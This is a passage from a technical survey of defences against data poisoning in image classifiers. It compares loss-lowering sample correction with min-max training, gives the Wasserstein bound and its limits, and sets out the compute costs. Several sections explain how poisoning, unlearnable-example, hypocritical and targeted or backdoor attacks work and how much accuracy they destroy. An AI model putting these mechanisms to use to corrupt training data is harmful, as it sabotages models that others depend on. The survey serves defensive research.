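For the loss-raising poison, $r$ is 0.525 and the gradient has length 0.283. Correction lowers $r$ to 0.450 and the length to 0.225, a reduction of about a fifth. The gradient also turns by about 15 degrees because the pixels have changed. Correction also shortens the gradient in the other two rows, from 0.225 to 0.189 for the clean image and from 0.189 to 0.167 for the loss-lowering poison, although it moves both images away from the truth.

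Correction partly works as a limit on how much each sample can change the model. Unlike gradient clipping, it also changes the gradient's direction. But if correction brings a sample's loss close to zero, the effect is much the same as removing the sample.

Zhu and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation. On CIFAR-10, after an accumulative attack and its trigger batch, the model had 75.1% accuracy with gradient clipping and 75.3% with every sample corrected. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures were 88.3% and 88.7%. Zhu and colleagues label the correction baseline "adversarial training" and cite *Better Safe Than Sorry* for it, but elsewhere they describe its perturbations as reverse adversarial, so it is not entirely clear whether they raised or lowered the loss. Similar scores also don't prove that the two methods work the same way. To separate the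 effect of gradient length from that of the pixel changes, one could compare correction with a method that leaves the pixels alone and scales each gradient to the length it would have had after correction. If accuracy were the same, the pixel changes would be contributing little beyond their effect on gradient length.

### When the surrogate and the exact reversal disagree

The logistic model is simple enough to compare the two objectives term by term. Write $v$ for the validation gradient. The inner product that the exact reversal maximises is $-r\,(v\cdot x)$, and its derivative with respect to the image is

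$$-r\,v\;+\;r(1-r)\,(v\cdot x)\,w.$$

The surrogate always moves the image along $w$ and has no counterpart to the term $-r\,v$. This term moves the image in the direction the weights should change according to the validation data. The defender cannot work out that direction from the sample and the current model.

The other term lies along $w$, but its sign varies. If $v\cdot x$ is positive, the inner product is negative and the sample is harmful, so this term lowers the sample's loss. If $v\cdot x$ is negative, the sample is helpful, and the term raises its loss, which makes the sample move the weights more. The surrogate lowers the loss in both cases, so it weakens helpful samples as well as harmful ones.

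A greedy attacker who starts from the clean image and minimises the inner product chooses different poisons for the following two validation gradients. With $v=(-0.2,0.1)$, moving both weights further from zero would lower the validation loss, so the model is basically right and should be more confident. With $v=(0,-0.2)$, raising the second weight from its present value of $-1$ would lower the loss, because the model treats the second pixel too strongly as evidence against the label.

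| | Model should be more confident, $v=(-0.2,0.1)$ | Second weight is too low, $v=(0,-0.2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product on the clean image | 0.0090 | 0.0360 |
| Attacker's choice | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| Inner product on the poison | −0.0052 | 0.0227 |
| Exact reversal | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Surrogate correction | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| Inner product after surrogate correction | 0.0090 | 0.0124 |

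The exact reversal recovers the clean image from both poisons. The surrogate recovers it only when the model already weights the pixels correctly. When the second weight is wrong, the best attack lowers the loss, which removes evidence that would have fixed that weight. Surrogate correction then removes more of it, cutting the inner product to about a third of its clean value.

The surrogate is therefore most reliable when the current model is already good, which is also when the model has least to learn. If an attack has already distorted the model, or the stream contains something new, the model's errors carry over into the correction. Burn-in training on trusted data reduces this risk at the start of the stream, but this protection weakens as the model trains on more untrusted data.

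A related flaw of the exact reversal is that it also changes clean images. With $v=(-0.2,0.1)$ it would move the clean image to (0.4, 0.3), and with $v=(0,-0.2)$ to (0.2, 0.5). To first order, both changes reduce the validation loss, but over many rounds they would increasingly overfit the model to a small validation set.

### Loss-raising and loss-lowering poison in a larger model

Tao and colleagues' 2021 paper analyses both attack directions in a model with any number of features, rather than just two pixels, to show how large the effects become. Each example has one strong feature, whose average is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the label, and many weak features, whose averages are $+\eta$ or $-\eta$. All features have the same amount of random noise. An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can reverse the weak features, so that they point against the label with strength $\eta$, or exaggerate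 them, so that they point towards it with strength $3\eta$.

Tao and colleagues prove that a learner that perfectly fits either poisoned version does worse on clean data than one trained on clean data, and that reversing the features always does more harm than exaggerating them. A learner trained on the exaggerated version relies too much on features that are individually unreliable.

The table shows this calculation for $\eta=0.01$, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 10,000 weak features. The last column gives the result when a defender uses a model trained on clean data to apply the loss-lowering step, with the same budget, to the weak features before the learner trains on them.

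| Weak features in the training data | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy if the defender corrects first |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, strength $\eta$ | 92.1% | 89.7% |
| Reversed by the attacker | 50.0% | 92.1% |
| Exaggerated by the attacker | 89.7% | 88.0% |

The pattern matches the two-pixel example. Correction makes an otherwise chance-level classifier useful, but lowers accuracy by about two points when the data is clean or exaggerated. Many defenders would accept that trade-off if loss-raising attacks were common. However, correction depends on the defender having a sound model. A model trained on reversed data would give the weak features negative weights, so the loss-lowering step would push those features further against the label. A classifier trained on the result would score about 26%, well below chance.

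In real networks, the loss-lowering direction can do far more damage than this model suggests. In the 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers on several poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, all within a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on clean test images was 94.23% after training on clean data, 8.60% after training on data poisoned with noise built from adversarial examples, and 22.72% after training on data poisoned with the loss-lowering noise of "unlearnable examples".

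The figure of 8.60% seems to contradict the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that loss-raising noise, computed separately for each image, did not stop a network from learning, but the two experiments used different kinds of noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* calls the more damaging kind targeted, which normally means that the attacker moves each image towards a chosen wrong class instead of just away from the right one. This may explain the difference, and it means that knowing an attack raises the loss is not enough to predict how much harm it will do.

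### The same formula creates unlearnable examples

The correction step uses the same formula that Huang and colleagues developed to create unlearnable examples with what they call error-minimising noise. They apply it to a clean image to stop a network from learning, whereas Zhu and colleagues apply it to an image that may be poisoned, to help the network learn safely.

Correcting samples in a stream is probably less harmful than adding noise as Huang and colleagues do. They add it once, before training, so the network sees the same altered images in every epoch. In a stream, the defender computes each correction with the current model and uses it for one update, so the network has much less opportunity to learn a fixed association between the noise and the label.

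That association matters a great deal when every image in a class receives the same noise, which Huang and colleagues call class-wise noise. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%. They explain that the network can lower its training error by learning the pattern that marks each class, but ordinary test images don't contain that pattern. In the logistic example, correction is also class-wise noise, because the closed form depends only on the label and the weights, so all images labelled $+1$ receive the same change. Deep networks give each image its own gradient, so their corrections will vary more, but a defender who corrects every sample could check whether the corrections within a class share a pattern.

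The damage also depends on the model that generates the noise. Noise that lowers a trained model's loss is called a hypocritical perturbation. In 2022, Tao and colleagues generated such noise with a classifier they had trained to withstand perturbations of 2/255, and it lowered the accuracy of ordinary training from 94.23% to 75.92%. This drop is serious but much smaller than the one unlearnable examples cause. Tao and colleagues designed the noise to reduce robustness to adversarial examples, so it is not the strongest possible attack on ordinary accuracy.

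Zhu and colleagues' test on a clean stream gives the most direct evidence about correction itself. After 100 clean CIFAR-10 batches, a model with no defence had 84.4% accuracy, and the baseline that corrected every sample had 77.2%. The uncertainty about that baseline's direction applies here too. Still, about seven points without an attack is a large loss for a service that may rarely be attacked.

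### A low loss can hide a bad model

The word "hypocritical" comes from a different problem. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, consider someone who alters the images on which a company tests its model before release. Given an image $x$ that the model misclassifies, a hypocritical example is an image $x'$ within the budget that the model classifies correctly:

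$$f(x)\neq y,\qquad f(x')=y,\qquad \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon,$$

where $f$ here stands for the class that the model predicts. The false friend finds $x'$ by using PGD to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is again the correction step, although nobody trains on the result.

With a budget of 8/255, these perturbations can make almost any model look accurate. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels scored 9.8% on clean test images and 100.0% on hypocritical ones. The perturbations raised the accuracy of a VGG-16 trained on poisoned images from 12.19% to 99.49%, and that of a small, untrained fully connected network with random weights from 8.56% to 99.56%. Larger untrained networks reached lower accuracies on the perturbed images, 57.25% for a VGG-16 and 40.64% for a WideResNet.

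In sample correction, a lower loss is therefore almost no evidence that the image has been repaired. The budget usually contains a version of the image that the model classifies as $y$, whether or not the model is sound and whether or not $y$ is the true label. If an attacker or a careless user supplies the wrong label, the defender will alter the image to fit it. Loss and accuracy on corrected samples could also look excellent while the model gets worse, so the defender has to monitor training on images that have not been corrected.

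The low loss may also be fragile. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, adversarial examples built from images with error-minimising noise can still raise the loss considerably. The noise moves an image to a point where the loss is low, but the loss elsewhere within the budget may be much higher.

### The other "reverse adversarial perturbation"

A search for this method by name will find an unrelated attack. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, want to fool a trained model whose parameters the attacker cannot see. The attacker builds an adversarial example on their own model and hopes that it also works on the hidden one. Such examples often fail to transfer because they fit the attacker's model so closely that a small difference between the two models can make the attack fail.

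Qin and colleagues therefore look for an adversarial example that still works after a further perturbation. Let $y_t$ be the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $\theta_s$ the parameters of the attacker's own model. Leaving out an optional image transformation, the problem is

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_n}\ \mathcal{L}(x'+n,\,y_t;\theta_s).$$

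The attack succeeds when this loss is low. Qin and colleagues call the inner perturbation $n$ reverse because it raises the loss, which works against the attack. In each round they start $n$ at zero, move it in several small steps to the point where the attack is weakest, and compute the gradient there. They use that gradient to improve $x'$ and then discard $n$. Over many rounds, $x'$ settles where the loss is low at surrounding points too, so a small change of model weakens the attack less.

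They ran 400 rounds and added the inner perturbation only after the first 100, because the attack was too weak before then for the perturbation to help. In targeted attacks on Google's commercial image-recognition service, they report a 22% improvement over the method they compared with.

The confusion is greatest when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, write that version as a max-min problem with the true label $y$:

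$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \min_{\lVert x''-x'\rVert\le\xi}\ \mathcal{L}(x'',y;\theta_s),$$

where $\xi$ limits the inner perturbation. The inner step now lowers the loss on the correct label, so its arithmetic matches sample correction. But the attacker uses $x''$ only to decide how to move $x'$, and then sends $x'$ to somebody else's finished model. In sample correction the loss-lowered image is itself the output, and the defender's model trains on it.

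## Min-max training as a defence against poison

Min-max training perturbs each received sample to raise its loss, whereas correction lowers it. This doesn't repair the image, but it has a guarantee that loss-lowering correction lacks. Tao and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that a model with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned data also has a low loss on the original clean data, which the defender never sees.

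### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares the natural risk, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, which is the average loss on samples as they are, with the adversarial risk, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}$, which is the average of the highest loss within $\epsilon$ of each sample. Min-max training minimises the adversarial risk.

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean distribution and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ the poisoned one. Tao and colleagues measure the gap between them with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$. If every clean example is paired with a different poisoned one, with none left over, then $W_\infty$ is the largest distance within any pair, under the pairing that makes this largest distance as small as possible. Examples with different labels count as infinitely far apart. An attacker who changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$ and leaves the labels alone therefore stays within a distance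 of $\epsilon$. More familiar Wasserstein distances average over the pairs, so an attacker could change a few images beyond recognition and still stay within $\epsilon$ by leaving the rest unchanged.

The theorem states that if $W_\infty(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})\le\epsilon$, then for every classifier

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(\theta,\mathcal{D})\ \le\ \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\hat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

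The proof uses the best matching, which pairs each clean image $x$ with a poisoned image $\hat{x}$ that has the same label and lies at most $\epsilon$ away. The inner maximisation around $\hat{x}$ therefore covers $x$, so the loss at $x$ cannot exceed the maximum. Averaging over all the pairs gives the result. Tao and colleagues give a slightly longer proof, which also shows that the adversarial risk equals the highest natural risk of any distribution within $\epsilon$ of $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. A defender who knows only the poisoned data and the budget cannot prove a smaller bound, because the worst of those distributions might be the clean one.

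The proof does not depend on how the attacker changed the loss. The attacker may have raised it on some images, lowered it on others and added random noise to the rest, but the clean image is still in the search region. In the two-pixel classifier used earlier, the inner step moves the loss-lowering poison back to the clean image, so the bound is exact. It moves the loss-raising poison further from the clean image, to a loss of 0.913 compared with the clean loss of 0.598, so the bound holds but is loose.

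### What the bound leaves out

The defender has to choose $\epsilon$ by guessing the attacker's budget. If the attacker moved images further than $\epsilon$, some clean images lie outside the search region and the theorem no longer applies. Choosing a much larger $\epsilon$ avoids this problem but loosens the theorem's bound. Even if the guess is right, the inner step can push an image up to $2\epsilon$ from its clean original, because the attacker has already moved it by up to $\epsilon$.

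The theorem does not cover changed labels. If the attacker changes the proportion of examples with each label, even slightly, the ∞-Wasserstein distance becomes infinite. Swapping labels while keeping the proportions the same would force the matching to pair quite different images, and the distance would usually be far larger than any useful budget.

An upper bound is also useful only if training can make it small. The theorem holds even for a random classifier, and it doesn't guarantee that a classifier with low adversarial risk exists. PGD can miss the highest loss near an image, so the loss the defender measures during training may be lower than the true adversarial risk.

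The most important restriction for a data stream is that Tao and colleagues assume the defender treats the training set as a distribution and shuffles it. They acknowledge that an attacker could exploit the sequence if the data arrived in order, and leave that case to future work. For fixed parameters, the inequality still holds on each batch of a stream. But it limits only the loss on that batch's clean originals, not how the next update changes the parameters, which an accumulative attacker exploits.

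### Comparing min-max training with correction

Tao and colleagues' model has one strong feature and many weak ones. The settings are as before, and the defender has the same budget of $2\eta$ as the attacker. The best linear classifier under min-max training weights each feature in proportion to its strength minus the budget, or gives it zero weight if the result is negative. Weak features in clean data have strength $\eta$, which is less than $2\eta$, so the classifier ignores them and uses only the strong feature. If the attacker has reversed them, it ignores them for the same reason. If the attacker has exaggerated them to $3\eta$, subtracting the budget leaves $\eta$, their true strength.

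The table gives the resulting accuracy on clean data, next to the earlier figures for ordinary training and for a defender who corrects the weak features using a sound model.

| Weak features in the training data | Ordinary training | Correction first | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| Reversed by the attacker | 50.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Exaggerated by the attacker | 89.7% | 88.0% | 92.1% |

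Each defence recovers the clean result against one attack but does worse elsewhere. Min-max training lowers the result by eight points when there is no attack, compared with a little over two for correction. But its result never falls below 84.1% here, and it doesn't need a sound model to start from.

### How well it works on images

To test the defence on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues poisoned every training image, trained a ResNet-18 on the result and measured its accuracy on clean test images. The attacker and defender each had a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the defender used seven PGD steps. One of the six attacks, L2C, came from earlier work and trains a separate network to generate the noise. Of the five simpler attacks, two perturb each image individually, one towards a wrong class and the other towards a lower loss on the image's own label. Another two do the same with a single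 pattern for each class, and the last adds one random pattern per class.

The table also includes training with random noise inside the budget and friendly adversarial training (FAT), a milder variant of min-max training.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Random noise | Min-max training | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% | 87.43% |
| L2C | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% | 85.51% |
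| Each image moved towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% | 86.05% |
| Each image's loss lowered | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% | 88.98% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% | 84.39% |
| One pattern per class, lowering the loss | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% | 84.22% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% | 87.78% |

The defence works very well against these attacks. Five of the six reduce the accuracy of ordinary training to between 9% and 16%, and min-max training restores it to at least 82% every time. Random noise of the same size achieves almost nothing by comparison, so the benefit comes from searching for the worst perturbation and not just from adding noise to the images.

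Min-max training lowers accuracy on clean data from 94.62% to 85.18%. A service would lose those nine points all the time, even if it were rarely attacked. FAT reduces the drop to about seven points, and Tao and colleagues suggest that it does better because it uses a tighter bound on the risk.

Under min-max training, the model trained on images altered to lower the loss scored 86.74%, compared with 85.18% for the model trained on clean images. The small model predicts the same effect for exaggerated features. But these figures come from single runs, and training with one of the patterns towards a wrong class also gave a higher score than training on clean images, so I wouldn't rely on a difference of one or two points.

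Random class patterns were the fastest attack to generate and among the most damaging. They took about six seconds, compared with more than five days for L2C, and reduced accuracy under ordinary training to chance. Noise built with one network mostly transferred to others, although the random patterns had no effect on DenseNet-121, another standard image network.

In a second experiment, Tao and colleagues varied the defender's budget. They limited the total (Euclidean) change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, and gave the attacker a budget of 0.5. Under the theorem, the defender should also use 0.5. In practice the best budget was about 0.4 against the class-wise optimised patterns, 0.25 against the individual perturbations and only 0.1 against the random patterns. Larger budgets did slightly worse. The guarantee therefore requires a larger budget than these attacks call for,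 and a defender who follows it loses some accuracy, but one who uses a smaller budget is relying on an assumption about the type of attack.

The shape of the search region can matter more than its size. One test used images with a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Networks learn to classify these images by the easy digit and ignore the photograph, so Tao and colleagues treat the digit as a kind of poison. Earlier researchers used min-max training with a budget of 0.3 on every pixel, but accuracy was only 49% to 52% once the digits were randomised, which is chance for two classes. Tao and colleagues let the inner step change the digit without limit but kept the photograph fixed, and accuracy with randomised digits rose to between 88.6% and 91.2%. This required knowing which half of the image held the misleading feature, which a defender facing an unknown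 attacker would not know.

They also found that adding clean examples to the poisoned set helped both ordinary and min-max training, and they recommend combining the two. That is useful for a stream, because the burn-in data is usually still available to mix into later batches.

### A mismatch over the direction of the loss

Zhu and colleagues cite this theorem as the reason for correcting samples by reverse adversarial generation, but, as explained earlier, the guarantee no longer holds once the sign is changed. They also credit Tao and colleagues' paper with lowering a sample's loss on its own label as a principled defence, but Tao and colleagues use that operation to poison data, in two of their five simple attacks.

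The mismatch also affects the adversarial training baseline, "AT", that Zhu and colleagues compare with their own method, Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction (DSC). It is unclear whether AT raises or lowers the loss, and they give no formula for it. They call its perturbations reverse adversarial, and they write in an appendix that DSC with a low threshold behaves like AT because it treats every example as poison. With a low threshold, DSC runs its loss-lowering steps on almost every sample, so it behaves like AT only if AT also lowers the loss.

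Other details suggest that AT uses perturbations that raise the loss. Its name and citation both refer to such a method. Zhu and colleagues also compare AT with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training that in their standard form search for harmful perturbations. They attribute the variants' poor results to their trading natural accuracy for adversarial robustness.

The public code from Zhu and colleagues could show whether the AT step raises or lowers the loss, but its instructions do not give the direction. The same script runs ordinary training, AT and DSC, with one option to choose between them. On balance, the paper's wording suggests that the step lowers the loss, but confirming this would require checking the script's update rule or asking the researchers.

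If AT lowers the loss, then AT and DSC differ mainly in whether they select samples. The comparison is then a fair test of selection, but it doesn't show how Tao and colleagues' defence performs on a stream. If AT raises the loss, the methods differ both in selection and in the direction in which they change the loss, and nobody can tell from the scores which difference produced the improvement.

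Part of the trouble is terminology. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) calls inputs made by minimising the loss "inverse adversarial examples" and treats them as the opposite of adversarial examples. Having separate names makes it much harder to mistakenly apply a theorem about one kind to the other.

### Training against targeted poison

Tao and colleagues defend against attacks on overall accuracy. A targeted attacker wants the model to give one image $x_t$ a wrong label $y_t$, and prefers to leave its other predictions unchanged. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extends adversarial training to targeted attacks and backdoors.

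Write $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the training images $x$, $\Delta$ for the defender's, and $\theta(\cdot)$ for the parameters that result from training on the images in the bracket. The ideal game is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(x_t,y_t;\theta(x+\delta+\Delta)\big).$$

The attacker and the defender both change the same training images, the attacker to lower the loss on the wrong label and the defender to raise it. Any method for approximating the attacker's bilevel problem therefore also works for the defender, who can reuse published attack code almost unchanged.

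If the defender could see $\delta$, the solution would be to set $\Delta=-\delta$, which is perfect sample correction. In reality the defender doesn't know the target or the change. Geiping and colleagues therefore give up on undoing the real attack. They simulate attacks on randomly chosen targets and train the model to resist them. With each batch, the defender does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into a group of images to poison and a group of stand-in targets.
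2. Give the stand-in targets a wrong label for the purposes of the simulated attack.
3. Run a known poisoning attack on the first group, so that training on it would push the model towards the wrong labels.
4. Put the two groups back together, with all their correct labels, and take an ordinary training step.

The last step teaches the model to classify the targets correctly even while it trains on images designed to make it misclassify them. The procedure doesn't have to identify any real poison, as a filter does, and it doesn't need the trusted data required for correction with a validation gradient.

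Geiping and colleagues' worked example uses gradient matching, the attack described earlier in which training on the poison imitates the gradient of the attacker's goal. The original attack takes 250 optimisation steps, while theirs takes five. Five steps would make a weak attack if the attacker were working on a separate model, but the defender can attack the exact model being trained. They also follow the real attack in how they choose the wrong label. Random labels would produce gradients that point in many directions and largely cancel out, so they pick the most common class among the images to be poisoned.

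Geiping and colleagues tested the defence against several kinds of targeted attack and a hidden-trigger backdoor attack. They report that it withstands attackers who adapt to it, and that it loses less accuracy than ordinary adversarial training or differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to them. They also show that some familiar data augmentation methods are special cases of the defence. For example, if the simulated attacker faintly superimposes the target on the poison images, the procedure becomes mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

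However, the defence is only as good as its simulated attacker. Against accumulative poisoning, the simulation would need stand-ins for both the trigger batch and the target. Pang and colleagues' attack also requires second derivatives at every step, so the defence would be awkward to use on streaming data.

### Attacks that survive min-max training

The theorem is correct, so an attacker has to work around it to beat a min-max defender. The most obvious way is to exceed the defender's budget. Another is to attack something the theorem doesn't cover, such as the finished model's resistance to adversarial examples. Many people use min-max training to get that resistance, but the theorem bounds only the loss on clean inputs.

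Tao and colleagues' 2022 paper calls an attack on that resistance a stability attack. It shows that min-max training with the usual budget can fail against perturbations that strengthen the weak features. In the small model, it fails because the classifier relies on the weak features again. After min-max training on exaggerated features, the classifier has 92.1% accuracy on clean inputs, but an adversary who may change each feature of a test input by $2\eta$ reduces its accuracy to 48.9%. A classifier trained in the same way on clean data ignores the weak features and keeps 83.6% accuracy under the same attack.

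The paper proposes a larger defence budget in response. In the small model, a budget of $3\eta$ is enough to cancel the exaggerated features, and accuracy under attack returns to 83.6%, but accuracy on clean inputs falls from 92.1% to 84.1%. A service that needs only clean accuracy has no reason to use the larger budget, since the stability attack hardly reduces clean accuracy.

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that lowers a min-max model's clean accuracy even when the defender's budget equals the attacker's. Researchers had broadly agreed that poison does little harm to such a model if the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. The attack perturbs the training images to entangle the features of different classes, making each image look less like its own class or more like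 another. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 on both sides, it lowers accuracy by 13.31 points. Wen and colleagues estimate that this drop is seven times what earlier attacks achieved, and about the same as discarding 83% of the training data would cause.

This is consistent with the theorem, which still guarantees a low natural risk on the clean data if the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is low. Entangled features make that adversarial risk, the right-hand side of the inequality, hard to reduce. Images of different classes become harder to separate once the inner step has moved them as well.

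Raising the training budget isn't an obvious remedy, because it increases the overlap between classes. Wen and colleagues found that the attack also worked at higher training budgets, with partly poisoned data and on other network architectures. Still, a min-max model that loses 13 points does far better than an ordinary model that falls to chance. I think the result limits how much the guarantee is worth but doesn't justify abandoning the defence.

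Sample correction would probably struggle with entangled images too. Lowering the loss moves an image back towards its own class as the current model has learned it, but a model already trained on entangled data has learned that class poorly.

### When the attacker changes labels

Neither min-max training on pixels nor loss-lowering correction fixes false labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) extends the bilevel game to labels with a method called FLORAL.

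FLORAL uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it or on its wrong side. During training, a simulated attacker flips labels that strongly influence that boundary, and the model then updates on the altered labels by projected gradient descent. Bal and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The two players have different objectives, which makes FLORAL closer to the original poisoning problem than to ordinary min-max training, where one player minimizes the same loss that the other maximizes.

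The budget also limits how many labels an attacker can replace, rather than how much each image can change, as it does in an attack on pixels. Bal and colleagues prove convergence results for their algorithm and report that, as the attacker's budget grows, it stays more accurate than other robust methods and than RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The approach isn't confined to small problems, because a support vector machine can use features from a larger network. However, it protects only the final classifier, and poison may already have affected the network that supplies the features.

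## Why the inner optimisation is costly, and cheaper substitutes

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output and loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Each correction step adds another pair of passes, because the gradient has to be recalculated whenever the image changes. With $K$ correction steps before each update, training takes $K+1$ pairs of passes per update instead of one. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would require eight pairs. Min-max training takes the same number of passes, since raising the loss requires as much computation as lowering it.

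A correction step takes less work than a weight update, though each uses one forward and one backward pass. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes one unit of work and a full backward pass takes two, one for the gradients that travel back through the layers and one for the gradients of the weights. A correction step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes two units instead of three. Ten correction steps and an update then take about 23 units, which is nearly eight times the work of an update alone, rather than the eleven times it would be if every step took as much work as an update. The exact reversal takes more work because it also needs a validation gradient and second derivatives.

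Extra hardware can speed up the inner optimisation only to a limited extent. Several processors can divide the images in a batch between them, but the steps for each image must run in order, because each step starts from the image that the previous one produced. Batches are also hard to process in parallel, since the learner should correct each one using the parameters as updated on the previous batch. It could correct the next batch while still training on the current one, but the parameters it used would be one update old.

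### When batches arrive faster than the learner can correct them

A slow defence only delays the finished model when the dataset is fixed, but on a stream it has to keep up with the incoming data. For example, if a service receives a batch every 0.5 seconds and a forward and backward pass takes 0.1 seconds, ordinary training uses a fifth of the available time. Correction with $K$ steps takes $0.1(K+1)$ seconds per batch, so the service has time for at most four steps.

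With ten steps, each batch takes 1.1 seconds. After an hour, 7,200 batches have arrived and the learner has finished about 3,270 of them. The rest would take another 72 minutes. A buffer would help with a short burst of uploads, but here the average arrival rate is higher than the learner can handle. The operator has to discard data, take fewer steps or leave some batches uncorrected. With the last option, the learner could correct at most 40% of the batches at ten steps.

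### Differentiating through training

Even the exact reversal described earlier looks only one update ahead. A more ambitious defender could look for the corrections that give the best model at the end of training. That is a bilevel problem, which Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, write in the general form

$$\min_u f(u,v^*(u))\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^*(u)=\arg\min_v g(u,v).$$

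For sample correction, $u$ would contain all the pixel changes and $v$ the model's parameters. The inner loss $g$ is the training loss on the corrected images, and the outer loss $f$ is the loss on clean validation data.

To improve $u$ by gradient descent, the defender needs to know how the trained parameters respond to a change in the pixels. At the end of training, the gradient $\nabla_v g$ is zero. A small change in $u$ makes it non-zero again, and the parameters must move by just enough to cancel that change. Working out this movement gives the gradient of the outer loss, known as the hypergradient:

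$$\frac{df}{du}=\nabla_u f-\nabla^2_{uv}g\,\left(\nabla^2_{vv}g\right)^{-1}\nabla_v f.$$

The difficult part is inverting the Hessian $\nabla^2_{vv}g$, the table of second derivatives for every pair of parameters. For a network with 11 million parameters, this table has about $1.2\times10^{14}$ entries.

Suppose $u$ and $v$ are single numbers, with training loss $g=v^2-uv$ and outer loss $f=\tfrac12(v-1)^2$. Training ends at $v^*=u/2$, the Hessian of $g$ in $v$ is 2, and the mixed derivative is $-1$. At $u=1$, the trained parameter is 0.5 and the formula gives a hypergradient of $(0.5-1)/2=-0.25$, so raising $u$ would lower the outer loss.

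Unrolling avoids the inverse by differentiating through each training step, as the 2017 poisoning method did. In the example, if $v$ starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.25, differentiating through one training step gives a hypergradient of $-0.1875$, while three steps give about $-0.246$. The estimate approaches the exact value as the number of steps grows, but each step adds computation. Pang and colleagues use a one-step objective for their stream attack, which is the shortest possible unrolling.

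Unrolling can run in forward or reverse mode. In forward mode, the learner tracks the derivative of every parameter with respect to every pixel and updates it at each training step. In reverse mode, the learner stores the parameters from every step and works backwards through them after training.

Implicit differentiation avoids computing the inverse Hessian in the hypergradient formula by iteratively solving $\nabla^2_{vv}g\,q=\nabla_v f$ for the vector $q$. Each step multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which software can do without writing out the Hessian.

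The next table applies Mehra and Hamm's complexity formulas to the example of correcting 100 CIFAR-10 images through 100 training steps of a ResNet-18. The images contain 307,200 pixel values, the network has about 11 million parameters, and each number takes four bytes. The figures exclude the memory that any training run needs for the network's activations.

| Method | What the learner stores | How the work grows | Memory |
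|---|---|---|---|
| Forward unrolling | A derivative for each pair of a pixel and a parameter | Pixels × training steps | 13.5 TB |
| Reverse unrolling | The parameters at every training step | Training steps | 4.4 GB |
| Implicit differentiation | The current parameters and the vector $q$ | Training steps plus steps for $q$ | About 0.1 GB |

Reverse unrolling looks manageable here only because the training run is short. The stored parameters would fill 880 GB over the 20,000 updates of Pang and colleagues' burn-in phase.

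Implicit differentiation needs far less memory, but the formula holds only where training has reached a minimum and the Hessian is invertible. Mehra and Hamm acknowledge that deep networks do not generally have an invertible Hessian. A model trained on a stream of data doesn't reach a minimum either, because new data keeps moving it.

### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

Mehra and Hamm propose to stop insisting that training has finished. Their method, called Penalty, adds a cost for any training gradient that remains:

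$$\min_{u,v}\ f(u,v)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla_v g(u,v)\rVert^2.$$

The algorithm takes $T$ steps on $v$, then one on $u$, and repeats this until both gradients are small enough. It then raises $\gamma$ by a tenth and continues. The steps on $v$ still multiply the Hessian by a vector, but the algorithm doesn't need to solve a linear system or store the training history.

At the best $v$ for a given $\gamma$, the gradient of this objective with respect to $u$ has the same form as the hypergradient. The remaining error comes from evaluating this gradient at parameters that are not fully trained. In the single-number example, $\gamma=1$ gives $v=0.6$ and a hypergradient estimate of $-0.2$. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 gives $v=0.512$ and an estimate of $-0.244$, close to the exact $-0.25$.

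The training gradient is zero at a maximum or a saddle point as well as at a minimum, so a small gradient does not guarantee a well-trained model. Mehra and Hamm therefore add a small multiple of the training loss to the steps on $v$ and reduce that multiple over time.

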